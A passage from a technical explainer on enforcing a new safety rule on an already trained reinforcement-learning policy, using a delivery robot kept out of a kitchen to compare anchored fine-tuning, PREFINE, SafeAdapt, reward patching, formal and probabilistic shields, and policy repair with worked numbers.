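has the same value for every route. Solving for pᵢ gives

pᵢ = qᵢ exp(−cᵢ / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(−penalty / anchor strength).

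With an anchor strength of 4 and a penalty of 4 per kitchen step, a kitchen trip with its two such steps has a penalty of 8. This reduces its weight from 0.96 to 0.96 × e⁻², or 0.13. The other two routes keep their combined weight of 0.04, so the kitchen's new share is 0.13 / 0.17, which is still 76%. Other penalties give the following results, with returns that exclude the penalty.

| Penalty per kitchen step | Kitchen | Bedroom | Garden | Expected return |
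|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 3% | 1% | 15.8 |
| 2 | 90% | 8% | 3% | 15.5 |
| 4 | 76% | 18% | 6% | 14.8 |
| 8.55 | 25% | 56% | 19% | 12.25 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 75% | 25% | 11.0 |

When the developers retrained from scratch with a limit of 0.5 kitchen steps, the right penalty was 2 per step. With the anchor, a penalty of 2 barely changes the robot's behavior, and meeting the same limit takes about 8.55. A self-adjusting multiplier would eventually climb that high, but the return would still be 12.25 instead of the possible 13, because the old policy took the bedroom three times as often as the garden and the anchor preserves this ratio, although the garden is the worse route. No finite penalty brings the kitchen's share to zero, so anchored fine-tuning alone can't enforce a hard rule.

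The developers could weaken the anchor. At a strength of 1, the penalty of 4 cuts the kitchen's share to less than 1%. But this also weakens the protection of other habits. Suppose the robot gives way to the dog in 96% of encounters, and errors in the new data attach a penalty of 2 to giving way. With an anchor strength of 4, it still gives way 94% of the time, but with a strength of 1, it does so only 76% of the time. The formula doesn't distinguish useful habits from forbidden ones, so an anchor that protects old skills also protects the trips through the kitchen.

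Another option is to move the anchor, so that each round of fine-tuning starts from the latest policy and stays near it. With a penalty of 4 and an anchor strength of 4, the kitchen's share falls to 76%, then 31%, then 6%. CPO's trust region similarly limits each update but not the sum of many updates. Old skills can therefore drift a little further in every round.

The formula is exact for three routes, but a neural network only approximates it. Training measures the distance from the old policy only for states in the data, so an anchor offers little protection at the stairs if no episode includes stairs.

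### Learning from good and bad examples

Taking logarithms in the formula gives

β ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) = −cᵢ + constant

How much fine-tuning has raised or lowered a behaviour's probability thus corresponds to a penalty on that behaviour. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method developed for language models, uses this relation to train without a separate penalty. Someone marks which of two answers is better, and training adjusts the model's probabilities to agree with that choice.

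Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026), in *PREFINE*, adapted DPO to control tasks. They start with a trained policy, a set of preferred runs with high reward and low cost, and a smaller set of dispreferred runs with high cost. DPO needs two actions to compare in the same state, but a robot's recordings rarely contain the same state twice. PREFINE therefore takes each recorded state and samples a second action from the policy in training. If the run was a preferred one, the recorded action counts as the better of the two, and if it was dispreferred, as the worse. With a⁺ for the better action and a⁻ for the worse, training minimises

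−ln σ( β [ ln π(a⁺|s)/π_old(a⁺|s) − ln π(a⁻|s)/π_old(a⁻|s) ] )

where σ is a curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the better action gains probability relative to the worse. For preferred runs, a second term also rewards the policy for imitating the recorded action.

The labels are noisy, because a sampled action may be just as safe as the recorded one. On a simulated walking robot, Verma and colleagues counted contradictory cost labels in about 54% of comparisons early in training and 38% later. The imitation term helps keep these errors from ruining the policy. Without it, return dropped sharply within the first 10,000 steps.

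PREFINE used 100 preferred and 20 dispreferred runs per task, and no new interaction with the environment. It was tested on 12 simulated tasks, with both rewards and costs scaled. A scaled cost below 1 meets the limit.

| Task | Old policy, reward / cost | After PREFINE, reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 0.93 / 8.04 | 0.93 / 0.13 |
| CarRun | 0.99 / 1.89 | 0.93 / 0.38 |
| HopperVelocity | 0.93 / 8.24 | 0.66 / 0.33 |
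| BallRun | 0.95 / 3.88 | 0.41 / 0.41 |
| CarCircle | 0.97 / 4.58 | 0.54 / 1.23 |

PREFINE met the limit on 11 of the 12 tasks, all except CarCircle. Verma and colleagues describe the result as expert-level performance, which fits AntVelocity but not the 12 tasks as a whole. Average reward across all 12 fell by about a quarter, from 0.87 to 0.65. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, just as the delivery robot must give up points when it leaves the kitchen route, but we can't tell how much without comparing PREFINE with policies retrained online under the same limits. On CarCircle, at least, staying within the limit did not require the loss, since another offline method, SafeDICE, met the limit and earned more reward.

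The data were also more convenient than an owner's would be. The program sorted the runs by their total cost, so no person had to compare them. The recordings came from a public collection that its makers built by training many policies with existing constrained algorithms at different limits. Good examples of compliant behaviour were available because somebody had already done the constrained training that fine-tuning is meant to avoid.

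### Keeping the old rules while adding a new one

An anchor makes forgetting less likely but doesn't rule it out. Anisimov and colleagues' method, SafeAdapt, replaces the soft penalty with a hard limit on the parameter values.

The method first lists every state in which some action could lead directly to an unsafe state, along with the safe actions there. It then looks for the largest box around the old parameters, defined by a lower and an upper limit for each parameter, in which every policy's most probable action is safe in all the listed states. To check a box, it passes the parameter ranges through the network layer by layer to bound the action probabilities. Developers can then fine-tune with PPO or any other gradient method, as long as they clip the parameters back into the box after each update.

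The check requires the safe actions in each listed state to have a total probability above M / (1 + M), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any listed state. For example, if M is 3 and three of four moves are safe, those three must have a total probability above 3/4. The most likely of them then has a probability above 1/4 and the unsafe move has one below 1/4, so the most likely action is safe.

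The proof needs four assumptions:

- The states and actions are finite in number, so that the program can list them all.
- Every listed state offers at least one safe action.
- The old policy already passes the threshold.
- The deployed agent always takes its most probable action and never samples at random.

In Frozen Lake, the agent trained with SafeAdapt had no falls on the old map, reached the old goal in 90% of episodes and solved the new map as well as an agent given plain fine-tuning. SafeAdapt guarantees that the agent still follows the old safety rule, but not that it stays good at the old task. In a second grid world, where the agent collects apples and must leave the poisoned ones, its score on the old layout fell from 1.96 to 0.91, no better than after plain fine-tuning. On the largest maps, which were 8×8, SafeAdapt lost some performance on the new task. The calculated bounds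 also become looser in deeper networks, which makes the certified box smaller.

SafeAdapt cannot add the kitchen rule. The old policy goes through the kitchen, so it fails the threshold for that rule, the certified box is empty and the algorithm stops. The developers could use SafeAdapt to protect another rule, such as staying off the stairs, while they fine-tune the robot to avoid the kitchen. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the box for that other rule contains a policy that both avoids the kitchen and delivers parcels.

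### Practising where the violations happen

Near the end of fine-tuning, the robot may enter the kitchen in only one delivery out of a hundred, so the other 99 training episodes show only behaviour that already complies. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (Marzari, Donti and colleagues, 2025) makes violations more frequent during training by starting some episodes close to earlier violations.

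Whenever the agent incurs a cost, the method takes the state just before it, widens each measurement into a small range, and stores the resulting region, merging it with similar ones. The next episode starts from a stored region with probability ε, and otherwise from an ordinary starting state. This probability falls during training so that the agent doesn't practise only the difficult cases. Despite the name, the method restarts episodes and doesn't reset the policy's parameters. It needs a cost signal and a simulator that developers can set to a chosen state.

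The experiments compared training with and without these restarts, using 50 runs per method. On a one-legged hopping robot with a speed limit, the restarts cut the share of training steps in which PPO-Lagrangian exceeded its limit from 57% to 4%. On a two-legged runner, they cut it from 33% to zero. The share hardly changed in robot navigation, at 46% and 44%, and rose from 44% to 59% on a power grid. The grid agent violated its limits more often when it trained on an unstable grid, but Marzari and colleagues report that it eventually learned to manage the grid better than the agent trained without restarts.

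By the end of training, both versions met their limits, and ordinary PPO-Lagrangian earned the higher return on the two running tasks. Restarts therefore help mainly when violations during training do harm or waste time. The study used restarts during ordinary training, not to fine-tune a finished policy under a new rule, so they could plausibly help with fine-tuning, but this is untested.

### Patching a learned reward

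The delivery robot's reward is a short formula, and developers can add a kitchen penalty in one line. Some agents instead learn from a reward model, a network that scores behaviour by its resemblance to demonstrations, and nobody can simply insert a line into that. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, leave the network as it is and subtract reward around selected states:

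new reward = learned reward − w × S(s), but never below 0

Each patch marks a point in the network's internal description of states. S(s) is largest at a patch and decreases with distance from it, and w sets the size of the reduction. In the standard procedure, the program accepts a patch only if the patch leaves the reward on the demonstrated states intact.

Patching changes only the reward, so the policy still has to learn from the new one. This took between 500,000 and 1 million steps in the main experiments. The method saves developers from rebuilding the reward model, but it does not make a deployed agent comply any sooner.

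Compliance can also remain poor after training. Patches for a distance rule reduced collisions in a simulated corridor from 1.90 to 0.27 per robot, but patches for limits on a four-legged robot's speed, tilt and hip movement reduced the share of steps that broke a limit only from 88.4% to 80.2%. Return rose from 2.89 to 5.22. The robot could still earn the task's own reward while breaking the limits, and about 78% of the training states broke at least one of them. When Malomgré and Simoens withheld the learned reward at every violation, the share fell to 1.9%, but the robot hardly moved and its return was 0.20. Most of these runs ended at about half their planned length, so the figures are provisional.

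### How much time fine-tuning saves

In the clearest timing comparison, PREFINE took about 1.5 hours on one walking task, while two other offline methods each took more than 10 hours on the same hardware. Verma and colleagues did not time it against full retraining in a simulator. Training on a simple task can take only minutes in a simulator as fast as the one in CRAX, so developers with such a simulator may save little time by fine-tuning.

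Fine-tuning saves more time when there is no simulator, because full retraining on a real robot could take years. PREFINE learned from 120 recorded runs. If suitable recordings exist, fine-tuning can take an afternoon.

The delivery robot makes thousands of decisions in an afternoon, and until the new policy passes its tests, the only policy available is the old one, which tends to choose the kitchen. The next change the user requests will require new examples, more training and another set of tests, which must also check that the robot still follows the kitchen rule.

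## Building a shield that blocks forbidden actions

A shield can enforce the kitchen rule while the developers prepare a better policy. To build one, they write the rule in a formal language and model the parts of the house that are relevant to it. They then compute the places from which the robot can follow the rule forever, list the moves that keep it within those places, and connect this list to the policy.

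### From the rule to the permitted actions

In temporal logic, the kitchen rule is

G ¬kitchen

where G means "at every step" and ¬ means "not". Rules about sequences of events need more operators. Alshiekh and colleagues use X, "at the next step", to write their three-second rule for the valve, which fills a water tank:

G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)

The formula means that if the valve is closed now and open one second later, it must also be open two and three seconds from now. A program turns the formula into an automaton, a small machine with just enough memory to detect a violation. The automaton for the kitchen rule needs no memory, while the one for the valve must count the seconds since the valve last switched.

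The model of the house must include the rooms, the doors and the robot's possible moves. It can leave out the parcel and the reward, which don't affect whether a move leads into the kitchen. It can be coarse but must be conservative, meaning that anything that can happen in the real house must also be possible in the model. It doesn't need probabilities, because the computation assumes the worst possible outcome of every move.

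Suppose the house also has a narrow service corridor. The robot can enter it from the hall through a one-way flap, has no room to turn round, and can leave only by two doors, both into the kitchen. Suppose also that every action moves the robot to another place, so it can't stand still. Let W₀ be every place that satisfies the rule, which here means everywhere except the kitchen. The program then shrinks this set in rounds:

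Wₖ₊₁ = the states in Wₖ with at least one action whose every possible outcome is in Wₖ

The algorithm stops when a round deletes no states. The remaining states form the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does.

| Place | Where the next move can lead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Not needed | Excluded from W₀ |
| Corridor, far end | Kitchen, by either door | Deleted in round 1 |
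| Corridor, near end | Corridor, far end | Deleted in round 2 |
| Hall | Kitchen, corridor, bedroom, garden | Stays |
| Bedroom | Hall, study | Stays |
| Garden | Hall, study | Stays |
| Study | Kitchen, bedroom, garden | Stays |

A robot that enters the corridor can no longer avoid the kitchen, so the shield blocks the flap to the corridor as well as the kitchen door. From the hall, the robot may move only to the bedroom or the garden.

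A third door from the corridor into the garden would keep the corridor in the winning region only if the robot could reliably reach it. If the floor is so slippery that the robot may slide into the kitchen instead, no action is guaranteed to keep it in the winning region, and the program still deletes the corridor. But if the robot could stand still, the whole corridor would stay in the winning region, because a robot that waits there forever never enters the kitchen.

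In the water tank, the same computation produces limits that are not in the written rule. The tank must stay below 100 litres and gains up to 2 litres per second while the valve is open. Opening the valve for the required three seconds can add up to 6 litres, so the shield blocks this whenever the level is above 93 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues' game for the tank has 602 states. The time to compute a shield grows in proportion to the size of the game, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review in *Communications of the ACM*.

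Once the winning region is known, the shield only has to check one move ahead. A robot that starts inside the region always has a permitted move. If the owner switches on the shield while the robot is in the corridor or the kitchen, the robot may have no permitted move, so the developers also need a fallback. The review suggests either a fixed action, such as braking, or the least dangerous action available.

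A pre-shield lists the permitted actions before the policy chooses, so it needs a policy that can use the list. If the policy outputs a probability for each action, developers can apply the list without changing the policy, by setting the probabilities of forbidden actions to zero and rescaling the others. A post-shield checks the action after the policy has chosen it and replaces it if it is forbidden. This works with any policy, but someone has to decide what the replacements will be.

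### Least interference

A shield built this way is maximally permissive, meaning that it allows every action that is certain to keep the agent in the winning region. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that no shield could allow more and still guarantee the rule. If the shield blocks an action, then whatever the agent does next, the model contains some course of events in which it breaks the rule. A shield that allowed the action could not guarantee the rule, because this course of events has a positive probability in some environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far.

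The proof compares shields that have the same model. In the real house, the robot might never slip from the corridor into the kitchen, but the shield would still block the corridor. A more precise model can therefore make the shield less restrictive without changing the rule.

Least interference also concerns only which actions the shield blocks, not how well the robot does its job afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues' post-shield replaces a forbidden action with an "arbitrary but fixed" permitted one. They suggest a better option, in which the agent ranks several actions and the shield takes the highest-ranked permitted one.

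### What the kitchen ban costs

As before, suppose the old policy takes the kitchen route in 96% of deliveries, the bedroom in 3% and the garden in 1%. Blocking the kitchen leaves a total probability of 0.04. Rescaling gives

bedroom: 0.03 / 0.04 = 75%

garden: 0.01 / 0.04 = 25%

The expected return is 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 8 = 11. The robot never enters the kitchen, but it earns 1 point less than the 12 it could get by always using the bedroom. Like the anchor in fine-tuning, the shield keeps the old policy's ratio between the probabilities of the other two routes. That ratio comes from occasional exploration, when neither route was worth taking, so it is a poor guide to which is better now.

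Blocking an action has the same effect as giving it an infinite penalty in anchored fine-tuning, but it needs no training. Unlike fine-tuning, a shield can't improve how the agent chooses between the permitted routes.

The robot's return under a post-shield depends on which action replaces the forbidden one. If the shield replaces every kitchen trip with a garden trip, the robot uses the garden in 97% of deliveries and its return is 8.12, compared with 11.96 if the replacement is a bedroom trip. The two shields are equally safe and override the policy equally often.

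*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lets developers choose this replacement. One suggested option is the permitted action with the highest estimated return. This would pick the bedroom, provided the old training produced such estimates and they are accurate for routes the robot rarely took.

### When some risk is unavoidable

On a wet floor, the robot may skid through the kitchen door whatever it does. A shield that demands certainty would then have no permitted action to offer. Probabilistic shields instead allow a small risk, which requires a model with probabilities. The risk of action a in state s is

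risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and V(s′) is the lowest probability of breaking the rule from there that any policy can achieve. The shield permits the action if its risk is at most a threshold ε. If no action passes, Pranger and Könighofer's shield falls back on the least risky ones.

The calculation usually covers only a fixed number of future steps. Over unlimited time, even a very unlikely accident becomes almost certain if it can happen at every step, so the shield would again block nearly everything.

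A threshold on each action does not limit the risk of the whole journey. Suppose driving close past the kitchen door carries a 4% chance of skidding through it, a wider path carries none, and ε is 5%. The shield permits the close path because the robot could take the wide one from then on. It makes the same calculation the next time and permits the close path again. After ten close passes, the chance of at least one skid is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%.

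*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows that a shield cannot always guarantee a limit on the probability of a forbidden event without interfering with policies that already comply. Imagine that a coin toss decides whether the robot starts in the hall or the study, and that the owner accepts a kitchen visit on at most half of all days. A policy complies if it visits the kitchen from only one of the two starting places, but not if it does so from both. The shield has information only about today's start, not about what the policy would have done after the other toss. To guarantee the limit, it must therefore block the kitchen from at least one starting place, even for a policy that visits the kitchen only from there and so complies.

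Heck and colleagues therefore study compromises. Assuming the worst about what the shield can't observe gives a pessimistic shield, which in their experiments permits the same actions as one that allows no risk. Assuming the best gives an optimistic shield, which blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions but has a weak safety guarantee. They also build shields step by step from logs of earlier behaviour. These keep the guarantee and permit more actions as the log grows, but they may need a very large log.

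Another approach is to give the agent a risk budget. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), the agent chooses an action and decides how much of its remaining budget to assign to each possible next state. The shield checks that the worst-case expected budget after the move doesn't exceed the current one. Every policy that passes is safe, and the agent can express every safe policy in this form.

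This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the agent has to commit in advance. With the coin toss, it would assign its whole budget to either the hall or the study. A delivery robot trained without a shield makes no such assignments, so its developers would have to add a rule for dividing the budget or retrain it.

Budgets can also enforce more complicated rules. *SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) tests the rule that the agent must have at least a 90% chance of always remaining in states from which it has at least a 60% chance of staying safe forever. When a proposed mixture of actions exceeds the budget, the program blends it with a mixture known to be safe until the result is within budget. The largest test was a Pac-Man maze with more than 100,000 states. The agent learned inside the shield from the start, and the method needs the true transition probabilities.

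### Correcting continuous commands

The delivery robot has so far chosen among a few moves. Many robots instead choose a speed or a steering angle, and no shield can list all the permitted values one by one. A common method is projection, which replaces a forbidden command with the nearest permitted one:

u_safe = the u in U(s) that minimises ‖u − u_proposed‖²

where U(s) is the set of commands permitted in state s. Suppose the robot is 0.25 metres from the kitchen door and can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared. It can stop in time only if its speed v satisfies v² ≤ 2 × 0.5 × 0.25, so v can be at most 0.5 metres per second. If the policy asks for 0.8, projection sends 0.5 to the motors.

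Projection makes only a small correction, but it leaves no margin for a worn brake or an inaccurate position. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey with its own benchmark, criticises projection for choosing actions on the border of the safe set and recommends research on adding a margin. In its tests, replacing unsafe actions outright worked better than projection or masking. Projection can also leave the delivery robot stuck at the kitchen door, since the permitted command nearest to "drive through" may be "stop just before the door".

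For complex robots, even the set of permitted commands may be too hard to compute. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains a network to predict whether a command is safe, then searches the commands predicted to be safe for the one closest to the policy's proposal. If the search fails, a separate fallback policy takes over. This extends shielding to systems too large to solve exactly as a game, but the network only approximates an ideal filter, so its prediction is weaker evidence of safety than a proof.

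### Training with the shield or adding it afterwards

Most research on shields concerns agents that are still learning. With the shield on from the start, an agent can explore without breaking the rule, and it gets used to having some of its actions replaced. But it may never learn the rule. If a blocked action earns the reward of its replacement, the agent has no reason to stop proposing the blocked action. Punishing blocked actions gives it a reason to stop, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

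In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in two grid worlds, a simulated car, the submarine game Seaquest and the water tank. The reported times to build a shield were all 2 seconds or less. Shielded agents never broke their rules. The shielded car learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. Agents in the water tank reached the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. In Seaquest, the shield made no difference to the score. In the larger grid world, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for blocked ones found the shortest path.

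In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of removing the shield from agents playing a two-player version of Snake. A player can win this game by eating all its apples first or by making the opponent crash. The shield calculated the risks of the next turn while the snake was moving along a corridor. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second even in the worst case, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps.

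Four agents trained with an incentive to take risks by cutting off the opponent. One trained without a shield, and another trained with a shield that allowed a collision risk of up to 1%. The other two trained with shields that had risk thresholds of 1% and 50%, and received a penalty of 100 for every action the shield blocked. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield.

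| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, 1% | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with penalties, 1% | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with penalties, 50% | 741 | 925 |

When the agents were run without a shield, the one that had trained without it won far more often than the others. It had learned from its own crashes, while the shield had prevented the others from crashing during training. Penalties helped but did not close the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties may have come too early. The agents were penalized for moves that might or might not lead to a crash several moves later, which made it hard for them to learn what the danger was.

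With the shield on, the four agents performed about equally well, with between 906 and 925 wins, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Adding the shield after training worked about as well as training with it, which is encouraging for developers whose agent is already trained.

However, the Snake agent had already learned to avoid collisions because it received a 100-point penalty for losing, so the shield only had to block its remaining mistakes. The delivery robot has learned to prefer the kitchen, so the shield would override its first choice in 96% of deliveries and force it onto routes it has rarely practised. The Snake result is therefore weak evidence of how well a robot performs when a new rule forbids its usual behaviour.

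Later work on control systems favours training the agent with the shield, or safety filter, that it will have once deployed. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), this removed violations during training and improved final performance with the filter on. It also reduced chattering, in which commands switch rapidly back and forth. *Turning Safety into Competence* also uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to reach its goals with fewer overrides.

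*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a suitable filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the constraints in mind, even if it has no information about the filter. The theorem assumes that the filter is present during training, so it doesn't cover a shield added afterwards. Such a shield can leave the agent with a lower return, as with the robot's 11 instead of 12, and closing that gap requires changing the policy itself.

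### What current tools can handle

The 2025 review shows how much the choice of threshold matters. A simulated drone had to deliver a package past buildings while wind pushed it off course with a probability of 5%. With shields that allowed a risk of 3% or 5% within 20 steps, the drone flew between the buildings but kept slightly farther from them than an unshielded drone did. It also learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded drone. A shield that allowed no risk made the drone fly all the way around the buildings, which lowered its final reward.

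Despite such results, Pranger and Könighofer find that shielding has seen little use in reinforcement learning, which they attribute to a lack of convenient software and the effort of writing a formal model. Their library, TempestPy, connects a shield-building program to the standard Python interface for training agents. For a family of grid worlds, it also writes the model automatically. On a slippery path beside lava, agents with shield thresholds of 1% and 0.1% had only a few accidents in training, while unshielded agents earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in.

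The automatic models cover only these grid worlds, and TempestPy has to store every state of a model individually, so it can handle only small models. According to the review, shielding can handle environments with billions of states. Both can be true if the developers first remove everything that doesn't affect safety, but this takes expertise. Some environments remain too large even then, though a floor plan of a house is easily small enough.

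### If the model is wrong

The main objection to shielding is that its guarantee holds only if the model is correct. When Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield, they count any event that the model rules out as a win for the agent, so the shield has no safeguards against such events. If the floor plan omits a door between the bedroom and the kitchen, the shield will let the robot drive through that door. It will also let the robot into the kitchen if the sensors place the robot in the hall when it is actually at the kitchen door.

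Alshiekh and colleagues reply that some model is unavoidable. If the permitted actions depend on the situation, the shield needs information about which actions are dangerous in each situation. So does any other method that must prevent the very first violation. Constrained reinforcement learning can do without a model only because it learns from violations after they happen. This explains why a shield needs a model, but a wrong model is still just as dangerous.

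Developers can reduce the danger by including in the model every possibility they can't rule out. If they are unsure whether the bedroom has a second door, they can add one to the model, and the shield will keep the robot away from that spot. This makes the robot safer but less useful, and it doesn't help with possibilities that nobody thought of.

When a model's probabilities are unknown, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use recorded data to estimate a range for each one that contains the true value with high confidence. The shield assumes the worst value in the range. Suppose the robot has driven past the kitchen door 50 times without skidding. The simplest estimate of the risk is zero, but a standard 95% upper bound is about 6%. With a threshold of 5%, a shield based on the simple estimate permits another pass, while one based on the bound blocks it. After 100 passes without a skid, the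 bound falls to about 3%, so the second shield also permits another pass.

In their experiments, shields based on single estimates could break the safety limit, while shields based on ranges stayed within it, and the agents' returns improved with more data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt et al., 2026) also accounts for the uncertainty of such estimates, and updates the model and the shield during training.

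Data can't correct every error in a model. In Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' method, the developers still decide which states exist and which are forbidden, so they won't learn from more driving records that someone has labelled the kitchen as a bedroom. The records must also come from earlier use or a simulator, because collecting them on the wet floor would mean taking the risk that the shield is meant to limit. The guarantee applies to the house as it was when the robot recorded the data, so the developers need new estimates after the floor is waxed.

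What a shield needs to model depends on the rule. Walls and doors rarely move, so a correct floor plan and a reliable position sensor are enough to keep the robot out of the kitchen. But if the owner made the rule to protect a toddler, keeping the robot out of the kitchen may not be enough, because the child may crawl into the hall, where the robot is allowed to drive. A shield that keeps the robot away from the toddler needs a model of how fast and in which directions a toddler can move. If the developers assume the worst case for the toddler's movements, stopping may be the only action the shield permits in a narrow hall.

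## Repairing the policy behind the shield

With the kitchen blocked, the delivery robot earns 11 points per delivery, while the best permitted policy earns 12. The old policy still gives the kitchen route a probability of 96%, so the shield rejects its first choice on nearly every trip. A policy that needs this many overrides is safe but often performs badly. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that the replacement actions are safe but not the best available. Most such shields also intervene only when the policy is about to do something unsafe, and by then a robot may have made a wasted trip to the kitchen door.

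Developers can respond in several ways, and researchers use the word "repair" for most of them.

| Response | What changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding an action | Only the command sent to the motors | A shield |
| Training on the overrides | The policy's parameters, through further training | Recordings of the shielded robot |
| Editing the weights | The parameters of one network layer, through a solver | A formal constraint and a list of inputs |
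| Adding rules | Some of the robot's choices, but not the network | Rules that improve performance |

Strictly speaking, only training on the overrides or editing the weights repairs the policy. Added rules stop working when someone removes them, just as overrides do.

### Learning from the overrides

*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* pairs a trained policy with a safety controller that simulates the next few steps. If following the policy is safe over those steps, the controller lets the policy act. Otherwise, it searches for a safe sequence that starts with the policy's proposed action, and executes that action if it finds one. If it doesn't, it executes the first action of another safe sequence. In a driving simulation, the car needed a new command every 0.03 seconds. The policy network took 0.0003 seconds per action, but the controller took 0.39 seconds, which was too slow. Fewer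 interventions would save computing time as well as improve the driving.

The paper's formal definition of policy repair appears to contain a slip. It asks for the parameters that minimise

E[ I{π_safe(x, π(x)) = π(x)} ]

where π(x) is the policy's action in state x, π_safe(x, π(x)) is the action after the controller's check, and I is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if not. This is the share of states in which the controller accepts the policy's action. Minimising it would produce a policy that needs as many overrides as possible. But the next sentence describes a repaired policy as one that rarely needs intervention, and the algorithms stop when interventions cease. The intended aim is therefore to minimise

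E[ I{π_safe(x, π(x)) ≠ π(x)} ]

which is the share of states with an override.

The simplest algorithm, which the paper calls naive, repeats three steps:

1. Run the policy and the controller together, and record each state with the action that the car or robot executed.
2. Stop if the controller never intervened.
3. Otherwise, add the new recordings to the old ones, train the policy to reproduce the executed actions, and start again.

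The controller's actions are weak training examples because it searches only for a safe sequence of actions, so they contain little information about how to do the task well. A policy that copies them perfectly also reproduces the loss in task performance they cause.

The paper's upper bound on this cost is too pessimistic. The paper concludes from it that the loss can grow with the square of H, the number of steps in an episode, when interventions are frequent. The proof assumes that each step costs between 0 and 1. The shielded policy behaves exactly like the original until the first intervention, and afterwards their costs can differ by at most 1 per step. The extra cost therefore can't exceed H times the probability of any intervention during the episode. If that probability is 10% and the episode has 100 steps, the limit is 10.

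The weakness is clearer in the delivery robot example. With its shield, the robot takes the bedroom route in 75% of deliveries and the garden route in 25%. If the naive algorithm copies this behaviour exactly, the overrides stop, but the return stays at 11. Copying can also make a bad replacement permanent. Suppose the shield replaces every kitchen trip with a garden trip, which gives a return of 8.12. The repaired policy would then choose the garden by itself in 97% of deliveries. Improving the shield's replacement later would not help, because the garden is permitted and so the shield would no longer intervene.

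### Staying close to the original policy

The improved algorithm looks for a policy that needs no overrides and otherwise differs as little as possible from the original. It doesn't need the original reward, which may be unavailable, because it treats the original policy as a guide to good performance. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the naive algorithm until it produces a policy whose recorded runs are all safe without intervention. If it can't, stop.
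2. Adjust the states and actions in those runs so that the actions move closer to the original policy's choices. A model of the car's motion keeps the adjusted runs physically plausible, and a constraint keeps them safe.
3. Train the policy on the adjusted runs.
4. Use the naive algorithm again to remove any new interventions.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the policy stops getting closer to the original.

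In the first experiment, a car with a weak engine had to climb out of a valley. The original policy reached the top in 83.8 steps on average, but it exceeded a newly added speed limit. After naive repair the car needed 89.3 steps, 5.5 more than the original, and after the improved repair it needed 84.9, or 1.1 more.

In the second experiment, a simulated car had learned to drive in the middle of its lane at 8 metres per second. The researchers then put a frictionless patch on a roundabout. The car had to return to its lane within five seconds of leaving it.

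| Controller | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from mid-lane (m) | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no slippery patch | 8.0 | 7.1 | 0.27 | 396 |
| Original | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 420 |
| Original with safety controller | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 454 |
| Naive repair | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 440 |
| Improved repair | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 | 413 |

The safety controller brought the car back to its lane but slowed it almost to a halt. Naive repair kept much of that slowdown, while the improved repair avoided it. When the researchers removed the slippery patch, the naively repaired car still steered inwards at that spot and briefly crossed the inner lane boundary, but the car with the improved repair stayed in its lane. Naive repair needed 5 rounds, and the improved algorithm ran for another 25.

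Staying close to the original policy works in the roundabout because that policy handles almost everything well except the skid. It works poorly for the delivery robot, because the owner has just forbidden its usual route. If distance from the old policy is measured by the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as in anchored fine-tuning, the closest policy that avoids the kitchen keeps the old 3:1 ratio between bedroom and garden, and the return is again 11.

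### Training a network to run without its filter

A shield normally stays on after repair, in case the policy still makes mistakes. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) instead use the safety filter only during training. Their network learns from demonstrations, some of which may be unsafe. Training alternates one step towards the demonstrated actions with several steps towards the nearest safe ones. If the network proposes 0.8 metres per second near the kitchen door, where the limit is 0.5, the safety steps lower its output towards 0.5.

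Recalculating the nearest safe action after every step helps, because a correction in one place can change the robot's speed in another. If a correction elsewhere lowers the speed at the door to 0.45, which is already safe, a fixed target of 0.5 would pull it back up, and the network may be unable to hit all such targets at once. With recalculated targets, the network only has to keep each speed within the safe range.

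In a simulated car race, this training reduced the share of episodes with violations from 15% to 1% and matched the lap time of ordinary imitation. Adding a penalty for violations to the training objective left about six times as many, even with the best penalty weight. However, the mathematical guarantee covers only the states in the training data, and Cao and Borrelli point out that the racing task does not meet its conditions. The method also takes more computation. A 1% violation rate may be acceptable to an owner worried about worn tiles, but an owner with a toddler on the floor should leave the shield on.

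### Editing the weights under formal constraints

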